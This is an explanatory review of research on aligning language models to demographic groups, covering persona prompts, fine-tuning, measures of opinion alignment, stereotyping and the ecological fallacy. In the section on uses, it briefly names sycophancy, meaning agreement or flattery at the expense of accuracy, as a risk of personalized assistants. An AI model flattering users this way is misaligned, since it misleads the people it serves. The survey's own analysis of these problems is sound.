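# Whether Personalized AI Can Be Aligned to Demographic Groups Without Reinforcing Existing Biases

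## What it means to align a model to a demographic group

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, including ones people disagree about. Group alignment means changing a model so that its answers reflect those of a specific demographic group, such as Americans over 65 or Catholics in Brazil. Developers can attempt this by adding an instruction to the prompt, training the model further, or adjusting its internal activity. It is an open question whether any of these methods can bring a model closer to a group's perspective without caricaturing the group or making the model less capable.

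Suppose a user asks an assistant whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die, and the assistant has a note from earlier conversations that she is 71, a Baptist, and lives in rural Alabama. The assistant could answer as most Baptists of her age and region would, set out the arguments on both sides but give the religious ones more room than usual, or ignore the note and answer her as it would anyone else. Ignoring the note would be the safe choice if the unadapted model didn't favor any group's views.

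### Why "no adaptation" already favors someone

Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so its answers reflect the views of the people who wrote it. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and usually reward the answers that human raters prefer. Both stages give the model default opinions, but these come from different people.

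In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured how closely language models' answers match those of US demographic groups. They released a dataset, OpinionQA, containing 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, along with the respondents' answers and demographic attributes. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without added context and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer option. They could then compare a model's distribution of answers with the distribution among all respondents or within any of 60 demographic groups.

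The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, W: the least probability one has to move, multiplied by the number of steps along the answer scale, to turn one spread into the other. For a question with N ordered options the score is

1 − W(model, group) / (N − 1),

averaged over all questions, so that 1 is a perfect match. Suppose there are four options and everyone in the group picks "a great deal". A model that always picks the neighboring "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

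On this measure, each of the 60 groups was closer to the US population as a whole than any of the models was. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative respondents and 0.768 with very liberal ones. text-davinci-003, a later model tuned on human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711, so it was closer to very liberal respondents than to very conservative ones, but further from both than davinci was. It was further from both because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while people within each group disagree.

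Every model poorly reflected the views of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. OpenAI had reported that its raters for an earlier system were mostly young people with college degrees, and almost none were over 65. That fits the pattern, but Santurkar and colleagues declined to infer a cause because OpenAI has not published who rated its production models.

Those models are obsolete, and results for newer ones are more mixed. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate their approval of open-ended answers on 20 contested issues from 0 to 1. GPT 5.4's default answers scored 0.72 with people on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 with those on the more conservative side. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick leaned the same way by smaller margins, and Grok 4.1 was about even at 0.61 and 0.60.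 Some default answers are noncommittal. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested models on 107 issues from the Swedish election. GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of them, while DeepSeek usually argued for the proposition on 38 and Claude on 21.

Models' alignment with demographic groups varies by more than party politics. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that, across Europe, models' answers match the values of religious people less well than those of non-religious people, and match those of Muslims worst of all the groups compared. Models differ in which age group they match best. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) studied models that label content in place of human annotators. When the prompt included no demographic profile, every instruction-tuned model tested agreed more with White annotators than with Black or Asian ones, and more with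 college-educated annotators than with less educated ones. Gender made almost no difference.

A default can also favor a group by what it leaves out. For the woman in Alabama, an even-tempered answer that never mentions faith is not neutral. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and marriage to 27 models. Their standard was lenient, and an answer passed if it mentioned prayer, a rabbi or a faith by name. The models still brought up religion less often than a survey of 1,125 people in the US suggested they should. That gap is inflated, because the researchers chose the 150 questions with the largest mismatch from a pool of 343.

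### Ways of steering, and two standards for success

The easiest way to move a model off its defaults is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with stated attributes, such as "a 71-year-old Baptist woman from Alabama." It works on almost any model and needs no access to the model's internals. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. OpinionGPT, for example, uses small add-on modules, each trained on what one group wrote in Reddit forums where, for instance, Germans answer questions put to Germans. Other developers train a model on a group's survey answers or reward it for reasoning that arrives at those answers. Most current models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning before the final answer. This text may not show how the model actually reached its answer, so a chain of thought full of references to scripture does not prove that the model reasoned from a Baptist's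 premises.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) supplied the definitions of successful alignment that most later work uses. A model has steerable pluralism if its response to a question is consistent with, or follows from, a perspective it is given. It has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if its probability of giving each answer matches the share of that population who would give it. If 70% of a group oppose assisted dying and 30% support it, a distributionally pluralistic model opposes it in about 70% of runs.

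Steerable pluralism is harder to define for a demographic group than for a doctrine. A dilemma may have only one answer that is faithful to strict utilitarianism, but it has several that are faithful to a Baptist's view, because Baptists disagree. Sorensen and colleagues accept that faithfulness is ambiguous in such cases, and they warn that broadly defined attributes invite stereotyping. Distributional pluralism avoids the ambiguity, but somebody has to choose the population, and a model that meets the standard will produce the population's harmful opinions as often as its members express them.

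*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalization under steerable pluralism and OpinionQA under distributional pluralism, so a common benchmark for group alignment measures a different property from the one a personalized assistant needs. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) interprets steerable pluralism as requiring a model to adopt the target's way of deciding, not just copy its outputs. The distinction matters because, in one domain of the paper's tests on organizational decisions, models that differed widely in how well they followed the organization's decision process were about equally accurate in their final answers.

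Beyond the US, the usual data source is the World Values Survey, which academics repeat every five to ten years in many countries to measure social, political and religious values. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) used 193 of the survey's questions to compare OpinionGPT with persona prompting. OpinionGPT came closer to each group's answers on individual questions. Persona prompting was marginally better at reproducing which answers go together, for example whether groups that value family highly also respect authority, but neither method came close to the human pattern. If a perspective consists partly of how opinions relate to each other, matching answers to individual questions is weak evidence that a model has captured it.

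### Three uses that need different things

Researchers and companies want group alignment for at least three purposes, and a method that suits one can be useless or harmful for another.

An assistant serves an individual member of the group, so its target is that person, and the group is only a clue to what she wants. Even with a perfect estimate of Baptist opinion, it will guess wrong about the many Baptists who hold the minority view. The risks here are wrong guesses about individuals, worse advice, and sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy). It is also not obvious that the assistant should take her group's side at all. When Stray and colleagues tested GPT 5.4, arguing the reader's own side of an issue raised approval only slightly. Those answers scored roughly 0.75, while answers that gave one short paragraph to each side scored 0.69 among liberals and 0.68 among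 conservatives.

A model acting as a judge labels content as the group would, such as by deciding whether older readers would find a post offensive. It is aligned if its labels, and the reasons for them, match those of real group members, rather than the views of one individual. The worst failure is to misjudge the views of the group the model is meant to represent. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that this happens often with persona prompts, and recommends using human annotations to correct the model's labels.

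A model used as a stand-in replaces survey respondents. Errors about individuals do no harm if they cancel out, but the spread of answers and the differences between groups must be accurate. One typical failure is homogenization, which makes a group's members look more alike than they are. Another is exaggerating the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles and 60–69% of it in the models' simulated answers. A stand-in should also reproduce a group's false beliefs, which would be a fault in an assistant. If a third of a group believes something false, a third of the simulated respondents should believe it too.

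Newer models still do not reliably stand in for demographic groups, and their accuracy seems to depend on the task. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimate percentages for groups, and the models got the direction of real group differences right about 79–83% of the time. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 640 personas run on GPT-6-sol missed the population's answers by 31 percentage points on average, no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini at 30. On three of five US questions, nearly all the personas gave the same answer.

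The surveys differ, so the comparison is loose, but *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation. A model can apparently contain a good deal of information about a group and still be poor at answering as its members. The paper compares three base models with their post-trained versions, the ones developers turn into assistants. Post-training generally made the models better at stating a group's percentages but consistently worse at producing them one simulated respondent at a time. When simulating respondents, the post-trained models exaggerated differences between groups to roughly twice their true size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

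The wording of the request matters for the same reason. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models the same World Values Survey questions with the same country cue phrased in different ways. When the prompt stated that the user came from a country, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.007 closer to that country's on a scale from 0 to 1. They moved 0.031 closer when the prompt told the model to answer as if from that country, and 0.073 closer when it asked the model to predict how someone from there would answer. The three phrasings had nearly the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's small shift in the first case need not be a defect, because a user who mentions where she is from has not asked to hear her compatriots' opinions.

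### The question and its three requirements

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, found that persona prompts sometimes improved a model's hate-speech labels but not the words it marked as its reasons. They concluded that future methods must "genuinely steer a model's underlying reasoning process" without sacrificing performance or reinforcing existing biases.

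These three requirements conflict with each other. The easiest way to make reasoning look like a group's is to fill it with whatever the model most strongly associates with the group, which is stereotyping. Performance and steering conflict whenever the correct labels come from anyone other than the group. If the correct label is the majority vote of a mixed panel, for example, a model that moves toward one group's judgment will lose points each time that group disagrees with the majority. A model that ignores every demographic cue adds no new stereotypes but keeps its default bias.

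"Bias" covers both false beliefs about a group and prejudices that members of the group really hold. A method that removes the first by matching the group more accurately may introduce the second. Santurkar and colleagues made this point about their own measure and asked developers to treat OpinionQA as a probe, not a target to optimize.

Most of the evidence on all three requirements comes from surveys and labeling tasks, and very little comes from assistants in live use. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 persona studies and judged that 60% used artificial settings unlike the way people talk to these systems. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. Some of the data is also old. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tests current models on answers Pew collected in 2019, from the same poll of economic attitudes that Grief-Albert and colleagues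 used.

Results from one test format may not carry over to another. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and found all of them to the left of the parliament's center. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the official summaries. They agreed most with the centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Even the referendum test asked only for a yes or no, which is seldom what the woman in Alabama would want from an assistant.

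## Choosing what to match: the majority answer, the spread of answers or the individual

A developer who wants a model to answer like a group has to decide what counts as a match. Take a question with fixed answer options, and write p(y) for the share of the group that chooses option y. There are three possible targets:

- The majority answer is the option with the largest p(y). If there are more than two options, fewer than half the group may choose it.
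- The spread of answers is the whole set of shares, which is what distributional pluralism requires a model to match. Writing m(y) for the model's probability of giving option y, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, measure the mismatch as ½ Σ |m(y) − p(y)|, which is the amount of probability sitting on the wrong options. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the model gives only answers that nobody in the group gives.
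- The individual's answer is whatever this particular person would say. The usual score is accuracy, the share of people whose answers the model predicts correctly.

Of the three uses described earlier, a stand-in should match the spread of answers and an assistant should match the individual. A judge should match the majority answer if its user wants one label, or the spread if the user wants to see how people disagree. Often, though, the model is given only the name of the group, and then a model that does well on one target does badly on another.

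### Why accuracy rewards the majority answer

In a hypothetical yes/no survey of two equal-sized groups, 60% of group A say yes and 40% say no, while group B's proportions are reversed. A model that knows only which group a person belongs to would predict 60% of people's answers correctly if it always gave the group's majority answer. If it instead answered at random in the group's true proportions, it would match the person's answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

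Always giving the majority answer is 8 points more accurate, but it gives a much worse picture of the groups. Real members of A are 20 points more likely to say yes than members of B. In the model's answers the difference is 100 points, because everyone in A says yes and nobody in B does.

Mixing the two strategies doesn't help. If the model says yes for a fraction q of group A, its accuracy there is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, so every answer the model gives to represent the minority lowers its accuracy on average. Rewarding accuracy alone therefore rewards stereotyping whenever the model knows only the group, even if the developer has no prejudices and the data are perfect.

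The same trade-off appears in statistical models other than language models. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with a random forest, a standard prediction method, on a Mandarin-language survey. The random forest, which was trained on real respondents, predicted 58% of answers correctly, compared with 52% for the best language model and 47% for always guessing the most common answer. But the random forest's answers varied less. Its variance ratio, which measures how much of the variation in real answers is preserved, was 0.72, compared with 0.84–0.85 for the language models.

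Tests of AI judges can have the same bias. A common way to approve a judge is to check whether it agrees with human annotators as well as another human would. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated this with annotators from a larger and a smaller group. A judge that followed the larger group could pass even if it was somewhat noisier than the humans, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it was less noisy than the humans.

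One remedy is to have the model output a probability of yes and to penalize its error, for example by the squared difference between that probability and the person's answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. For group A, a prediction of 100% has an average penalty of 0.40, while a prediction of 60% has the lowest possible, 0.24. Some newer training methods change the reward for a similar reason. But this only helps if somebody uses the probability. If an assistant estimates 60% but replies as if the answer were certainly yes, it is matching the majority answer again.

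### Why matching the spread is not enough

Always giving the majority answer does very badly on Meister and colleagues' measure, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.71 across US political and demographic groups, national populations and readers' interest in books. Spreading the probability evenly over all the options, which requires no knowledge of the group, scored 0.36. Claude 3 Opus, the best model they tested, scored 0.23 when it stated the percentages directly.

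Here too, models give different results when they state a group's percentages than when they answer as its members. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that a model asked to answer as one person returns the most probable response almost every time. When the models gave percentages, they instead made ideological groups look more divided than they are, especially liberals.

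A model can also come close to each group's answers without capturing how the groups differ. In the example above, a model that answers yes half the time regardless of group is only 10 points off for each group, yet it shows no difference between A and B. *Population Fidelity* (2026) found this problem in real data when it compared models' estimates for demographic groups with a baseline that gave every group the same survey-wide average. The baseline was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 model runs. Most of the models' apparent accuracy came from being near the average, and they seldom recovered the differences between groups.

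The same problem arises when current models predict the answers of broad groups. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures a prediction's accuracy by the number of real group members one would have to poll to match it. For groups such as men and women, reusing the survey's overall result was worth 179 respondents, while the best unaided model was worth 34. Across all twenty groups in the test, including ones that differ more from the population, the overall result was worth only 15 respondents, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 27. It therefore makes sense to score the differences between groups separately from the match to each group.

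Williams and colleagues found that a model can come closer on individual questions and still get wrong which answers go together, so it can produce people who don't exist, such as atheists who go to church every week. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured this by treating each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and finding how far real respondents are from the nearest simulated one. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as close as another sample of real people would be. On the US part of the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Answers drawn independently from the true percentages scored 1.16, and a statistical model that also reproduced the links between pairs of questions scored 1.04.

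The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage because the two statistical methods were fitted to the same respondents they were tested on. Larger models and more reasoning lowered some scores to about the level of independent draws, but no setting beat the statistical model with linked answers.

### What counts as stereotyping

Economists, sociologists and psychologists use the word "stereotype" differently. In some economic models it is a rational guess based on accurate group averages. A sociological tradition treats it as a false and derogatory generalization that comes from prejudice. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) follows a third approach, from psychology, in which a stereotype usually exaggerates a real difference between groups.

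In their model, people judging a group give too much weight to traits that are more common in it than in some comparison group. The representativeness of a trait t is the ratio

R(t) = share of the group with t / share of the comparison group with t.

In one version of the model, the share that people believe has the trait is proportional to

true share × R(t)^θ,

rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. The number θ sets the strength of the distortion. At 0 beliefs are accurate, and the higher it is, the more the most distinctive traits dominate.

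A group's most distinctive trait need not be common in it. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of the belief that people in Florida are old. In the 2010 census figures they use, 17.4% of Floridians were 65 or over, against 13.1% of all Americans, a ratio of 1.33. No other age bracket has a ratio above 1.03. The formula gives a believed share of about 23% if θ is 1 and 36% if θ is 3. When θ is 3, people 65 or over appear to be the largest age bracket in the state, though they are the smallest.

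The same formula with θ = 1 turns the 60/40 and 40/60 split into 77/23 and 23/77:

| How the model answers | "Yes" in group A | "Yes" in group B | Difference | People it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the group and tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| Samples the true proportions | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 52% |
| Overweights distinctive answers (θ = 1) | 77% | 23% | 54 points | 55% |
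| Always gives the majority answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 60% |

In this case each step toward exaggeration makes the model more accurate, but that isn't always true, because a group's distinctive answer can differ from its majority answer. Suppose 70% of group A and 55% of group B say yes. A model that always gives the majority answer says yes for both groups, so the difference between them disappears. A model that overweights distinctive answers, again with θ = 1, answers yes for 82% of A and 39% of B, which turns B's majority into a minority.

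Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea by showing people 25 cartoon girls, 13 in T-shirts of one color and 12 in another, next to 25 cartoon boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colors, 35% of participants wrongly said the rarer color was the more common one among the girls. When only the girls wore the rarer color, 46% made this mistake, although the girls' shirts were the same in both cases. The effect appeared in most versions of the experiment but not all. Outside the laboratory, the evidence for exaggeration is stronger for beliefs about age and politics than for beliefs about race and gender, which many studies find roughly accurate.

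Language models seem to make the same kind of error about politics. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked older models, including GPT-4, where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on various issues. The models exaggerated the parties' positions more than human respondents did.

For group alignment it is useful to separate four things that people often call stereotyping:

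- A true group difference is a fact about the group, such as the 20 points between A and B. A model that reproduces it is not stereotyping, even if the difference is unwelcome.
- An exaggerated difference is one like the 100 points that the majority answer produces.
- Lost variety within a group, or homogenization, can occur without exaggeration, as when the model says yes for everyone in both groups.
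- A demeaning association links a group with something degrading, for example by assuming that a 71-year-old can't follow a technical explanation. Survey percentages will usually not reveal it, because it shows up in tone, in word choice and in what the model leaves out.

A model stereotypes, in the sense that matters for choosing a target, when it represents people as copies of a group prototype or overstates how far groups differ. Demeaning associations need separate tests, and a model can pass those while still making every member of a group sound the same.

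Treating someone as a group member is also a matter of degree. Fiske and Neuberg (1990), in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, argue that people's impressions of others range from relying on a category to relying on the person's own attributes. As *Social categorization* (2024) describes their model, people categorize others first, which brings stereotypes to mind, but attention and motivation can temper the stereotypes' influence. *The Dynamic Interactive Model of Person Construal* adds that with more attention or motivation, people may start to use information about the individual. An AI model that has only a demographic label can't do this, however carefully it reasons, because it has no information about the individual.

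### What a group label says about a person

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing a conclusion about individuals from a fact about their group. If 60% of group A says yes to a question, assuming that each member says yes is wrong for the other 40%. A 60% chance of a yes is a sensible starting point for a member if nothing else is known about her.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership adds once a model has examples of a person's own judgments. They trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 annotators would label toxic comments, then added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The model did no better with these groups than with random groups of the same sizes. For women, for example, it scored 62.3 out of 100 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random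 ones.

That result leaves open whether demographics help predict the judgments of people who aren't in the training data. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other judgments were in the training data, though an arbitrary ID number improved them more. The improvement from demographics was largest for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so the model was apparently using the attributes to identify individuals and had learned little about the groups. For people who weren't in the training data, the attributes made almost no difference.

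A more direct measure is the share of the variation in people's answers that demographics explain. In the 60/40 example, that share is 4%, because the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total variance is 0.25. The other 96% of the variation is within the groups, even though most pollsters would think a 20-point difference worth reporting. If a model always gives each group's majority answer, group membership explains 100% of the variation in its answers.

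Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated this share for ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Demographics, with some attitudes and habits where the data included them, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. The text itself usually explained much more. The figure was much higher for the 2012 US presidential vote, at 72%, but the predictors there also included political attitudes and behavior, so it is weak evidence of how much age, race and education could explain by themselves.

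Newer work mostly agrees that the share is small, and finds that it depends on the question. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), the largest analysis of annotators so far, found that no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect by itself in the two harmful-language datasets it analyzed in full. Earlier researchers had reported demographic effects in one of these datasets. Maurer and colleagues suggest that those effects may have disappeared because their method accounts for some people being harsher raters than others. They did find effects that depended on the text. For instance, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

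Large group differences do appear in some tasks. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined human labels and found that the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators. Even so, differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Outside labeling tasks, *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) found that demographic profiles are weak predictors of most workplace attitudes, with exceptions, and *PrivacySIM* (2026) found the same for people's privacy choices.

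A small share limits how accurately a model can predict individuals from demographics alone. In the example, knowing the group raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, and even a more intelligent model can't do better without other information about the person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The models at best matched the table's accuracy on US attitudes, and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on questions from the World Values Survey.

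Hu and Collier's percentages only approximate this ceiling. Their regression adds up a separate effect for each attribute, so a method that also captures combinations of attributes could do somewhat better. The ceiling does not apply to the spread of answers, since a model can reproduce the 60/40 split exactly even though group membership explains only 4% of the variation.

The share of variation explained also helps detect exaggeration. *When Synthetic Users Fail* used it to show that models overstate the influence of political views on attitudes to gender roles. The gap was even wider for confidence in banks, where political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers.

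### Groups defined by several attributes

A more specific group label, such as "Baptist women over 70 in rural Alabama" instead of "women", should be more informative about a user. It can also account for interactions between attributes, since the views of older rural Baptists may not be the sum of what is typical of older people, rural people and Baptists. But each added attribute multiplies the number of groups and reduces the number of people in each one. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports 2,535 demographic combinations in one widely used toxicity dataset. The dataset has 17,280 annotators, or about seven per combination.

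When only a few members of a group are surveyed, it is unclear what the model should match. If researchers poll 1,000 random members of group A and 60% give the same answer, the margin of error is about 3 points. With 100 members it is nearly 10 points. With 23, the number of non-binary annotators in Orlikowski and colleagues' toxicity study, it is 20 points. At that size, a real 20-point difference between two groups would often be indistinguishable from chance. The scores for those 23 annotators varied too much between test runs to show whether any of the study's methods suited them better.

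Researchers usually leave small groups out. Kumagae and Kaneko tested groups defined by up to eight attributes, but kept only those with at least 100 respondents. This is statistically sensible, but it means that results for "intersectional" groups come from the most common intersections, and may leave out the people whom a default model is most likely to misjudge.

Another option is to estimate a group's answers from those of a larger population that includes it. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found that Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for groups were worth 27 respondents without the survey's real overall result and 163 with it. Most of the gain came from simple arithmetic. The models often made similar errors for the group and the whole population, so adding the predicted difference between the two to the real overall figure canceled much of the error. The model then supplies only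 that difference, which is also where it is most likely to exaggerate.

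## Describing the group in the prompt

A persona prompt takes fewer resources than any other way to align a model to a group. The result depends on which attributes the prompt lists, how it words them, whether it includes examples of the group's real answers, and how the developer gets an answer from the model.

### Writing the prompt

Researchers mostly choose whatever attributes their survey or labeling dataset recorded, usually age, gender, race and education, and sometimes politics or religion.

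Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected demographic prompts from 47 earlier papers. Some told the model that it was a member of the group ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some asked it to think of such a person, and some presented an interview in which the person had already answered questions about herself. The prompts gave the demographics in an ordinary description, in survey-style categories ("a person of race Hispanic, and gender female"), or only through a name, such as "Ms. Garcia".

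Here are a direct prompt and an interview prompt for the woman from Alabama:

> You are a 71-year-old Baptist woman from rural Alabama. Should doctors be allowed to help terminally ill patients die? Answer yes or no.

> An interviewer asked you to introduce yourself, and you replied, "I'm 71, I'm a woman and a Baptist, and I live in rural Alabama." The interviewer now asks whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. Answer yes or no.

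Both prompts contain the same facts. A name could not replace these facts, because a surname does not show that someone is 71 and a Baptist. Studies that use names therefore mostly cover ethnicity and gender.

In a longer version, the developer also tells the model how the group answered related survey questions, in percentages, and then asks about a new question. A template in *Speak vs. Know* (2026) does this and reminds the model that the new question is about the same group as the examples.

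If the developer wants a single label or a piece of advice, one reply is enough. To estimate the spread of answers, the developer can read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, count the answers across many replies, or ask the model to state the percentages.

### Whom a profile helps and whom it hurts

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini tested plain demographic profiles on 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite work emails are and how intimate tweets are, each on a five-point scale. Each model did this with no profile, with one demographic attribute and with two. The researchers compared the models' ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people.

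They scored the match on the same 0-to-1 scale that Santurkar and colleagues used. The important measure is the change in score. For Black annotators, for example, this is the model's match with their ratings when prompted to answer as a Black person, minus its match with the same ratings when the prompt has no profile.

Twelve of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow requests. A profile improved the match for five of these, worsened it for five and made no difference for two, so the average effect was close to zero. But the effect differed between groups. Profiles brought these models slightly closer to White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but moved them further from women, Asian and Black annotators, and people with graduate degrees.

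The loss was largest for Black annotators, at 0.033. On offensiveness alone, it was 0.074 for Black annotators overall and 0.087 for Black women. Adding racial profiles to correct a model's default tilt toward White annotators could therefore make the tilt worse.

The offensiveness ratings suggest why. This table puts them on a scale from 0 to 1 and covers the instruction-tuned models:

| Profile | Group's real difference from the average annotator | Change in the models' ratings |
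|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than other annotators did, but a Black profile in the prompt raised the models' ratings by about 50% more than that real difference. A female profile also raised the models' ratings, even though women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did.

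A profile can also improve the score for the wrong reason. Without a profile, the models rated emails as less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 against 0.58. Profiles generally raised these ratings, which brought them closer to human ratings. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction that the named group differs from the average.

Base models responded better to a demographic profile in the prompt. The profile improved the match with human ratings for 10 of 11 base models and, on average, for every group. Without a profile, though, base models were further from the human ratings. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones.

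The sizes of these effects are uncertain because many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. For Black women on offensiveness, the plausible range for the loss is 0.051 to 0.132. The study also does not show how the leading proprietary models would perform.

### How many attributes to list

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested whether more detail about a person makes a prompt more informative. It tried every combination of the five to nine attributes recorded in each of five labeling datasets, using five small models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For most tasks, it measured agreement with the human labels using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, with partial credit for near misses.

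On toxicity, Mistral 7B scored 0.276 with no profile, 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation, and 0.271 with all eight attributes. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.157 with no profile, 0.294 with its best three attributes, and 0.240 with all eight. The full profile was not the best choice for any model or task, but it could still be better than none, as it was for Qwen.

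Results on the other tasks were less encouraging. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's score from 0.349 to 0.252. The exception was Gemma, whose score rose from 0.372 to 0.411 when the prompt gave the annotator's occupation. The effects were largest when the models had to name the emotion a person felt during an event. Adding the person's age raised Mistral's accuracy from 48% to 61%, while adding the field of study lowered Gemma's from 73% to 42%.

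Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three attributes work best, but their comparison probably favors short profiles. Eight attributes can form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, but only one full set, so short profiles have many more chances to produce a high score by luck. Their warning against assuming that more detail helps is better supported.

It is also hard to know in advance which attributes to list, because the ones that best explain how human labels vary did not reliably help the models. None of the 25 correlations between how well an attribute explained that variation and how much it helped the models was statistically significant, although each was calculated from only five to nine attributes.

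A richer biography doesn't necessarily help either. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) built personas from public records of people's behavior. When the records came from an unrelated domain, the personas rarely beat a plain list of demographics, largely because the people in the records differed from the group in the survey. Results improved substantially when the researchers could accurately assign personas to groups.

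### Labels, names and interviews

Lutz and colleagues tested nine prompt wordings on five open models, with personas covering 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios. The researchers deleted demographic terms repeated from the prompt, then counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. These included "resilience" and "strength" for Black women, "vibrant" for Hispanic women and "hospitality" for Middle Eastern men.

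Names and interviews produced fewer marked words than direct labels in all five models, and more varied texts in most of them. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to have more marked words and less variety, while descriptions of men were among the most varied. The models also sometimes answered English prompts in another language, up to 10.5% of the time for Hispanic personas and at most 0.8% for other ethnic groups. This seldom happened when prompts used names or interviews.

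Names may reduce stereotyping because they convey less about the group. When Lutz and colleagues gave the models 100 questions from OpinionQA, the best one, OLMo 2 7B, was on average 0.14 away from the real groups' answers with either a name or a direct label, where 0 is a perfect match. Presenting an explicit description as an interview lowered the distance to 0.12, but an interview that gave only a name left it at 0.14. For this model, names removed clichés without bringing its opinions closer to the group's. A name can also mislead a model, as when one surname associated with Black Americans produced a history enthusiast from Paris.

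The evidence for interviews is mixed too. When Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini repeated their experiment in an interview format, adding a profile did more harm to the instruction-tuned models, and the average effect was now negative for all sixteen groups. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result, because Lutz and colleagues compared different ways of stating a profile, while *LLM-as-a-Demographic* compared an interview that states a profile with one that doesn't. An interview may be the best way to state a profile even where leaving the profile out would work better. The tasks also differed.

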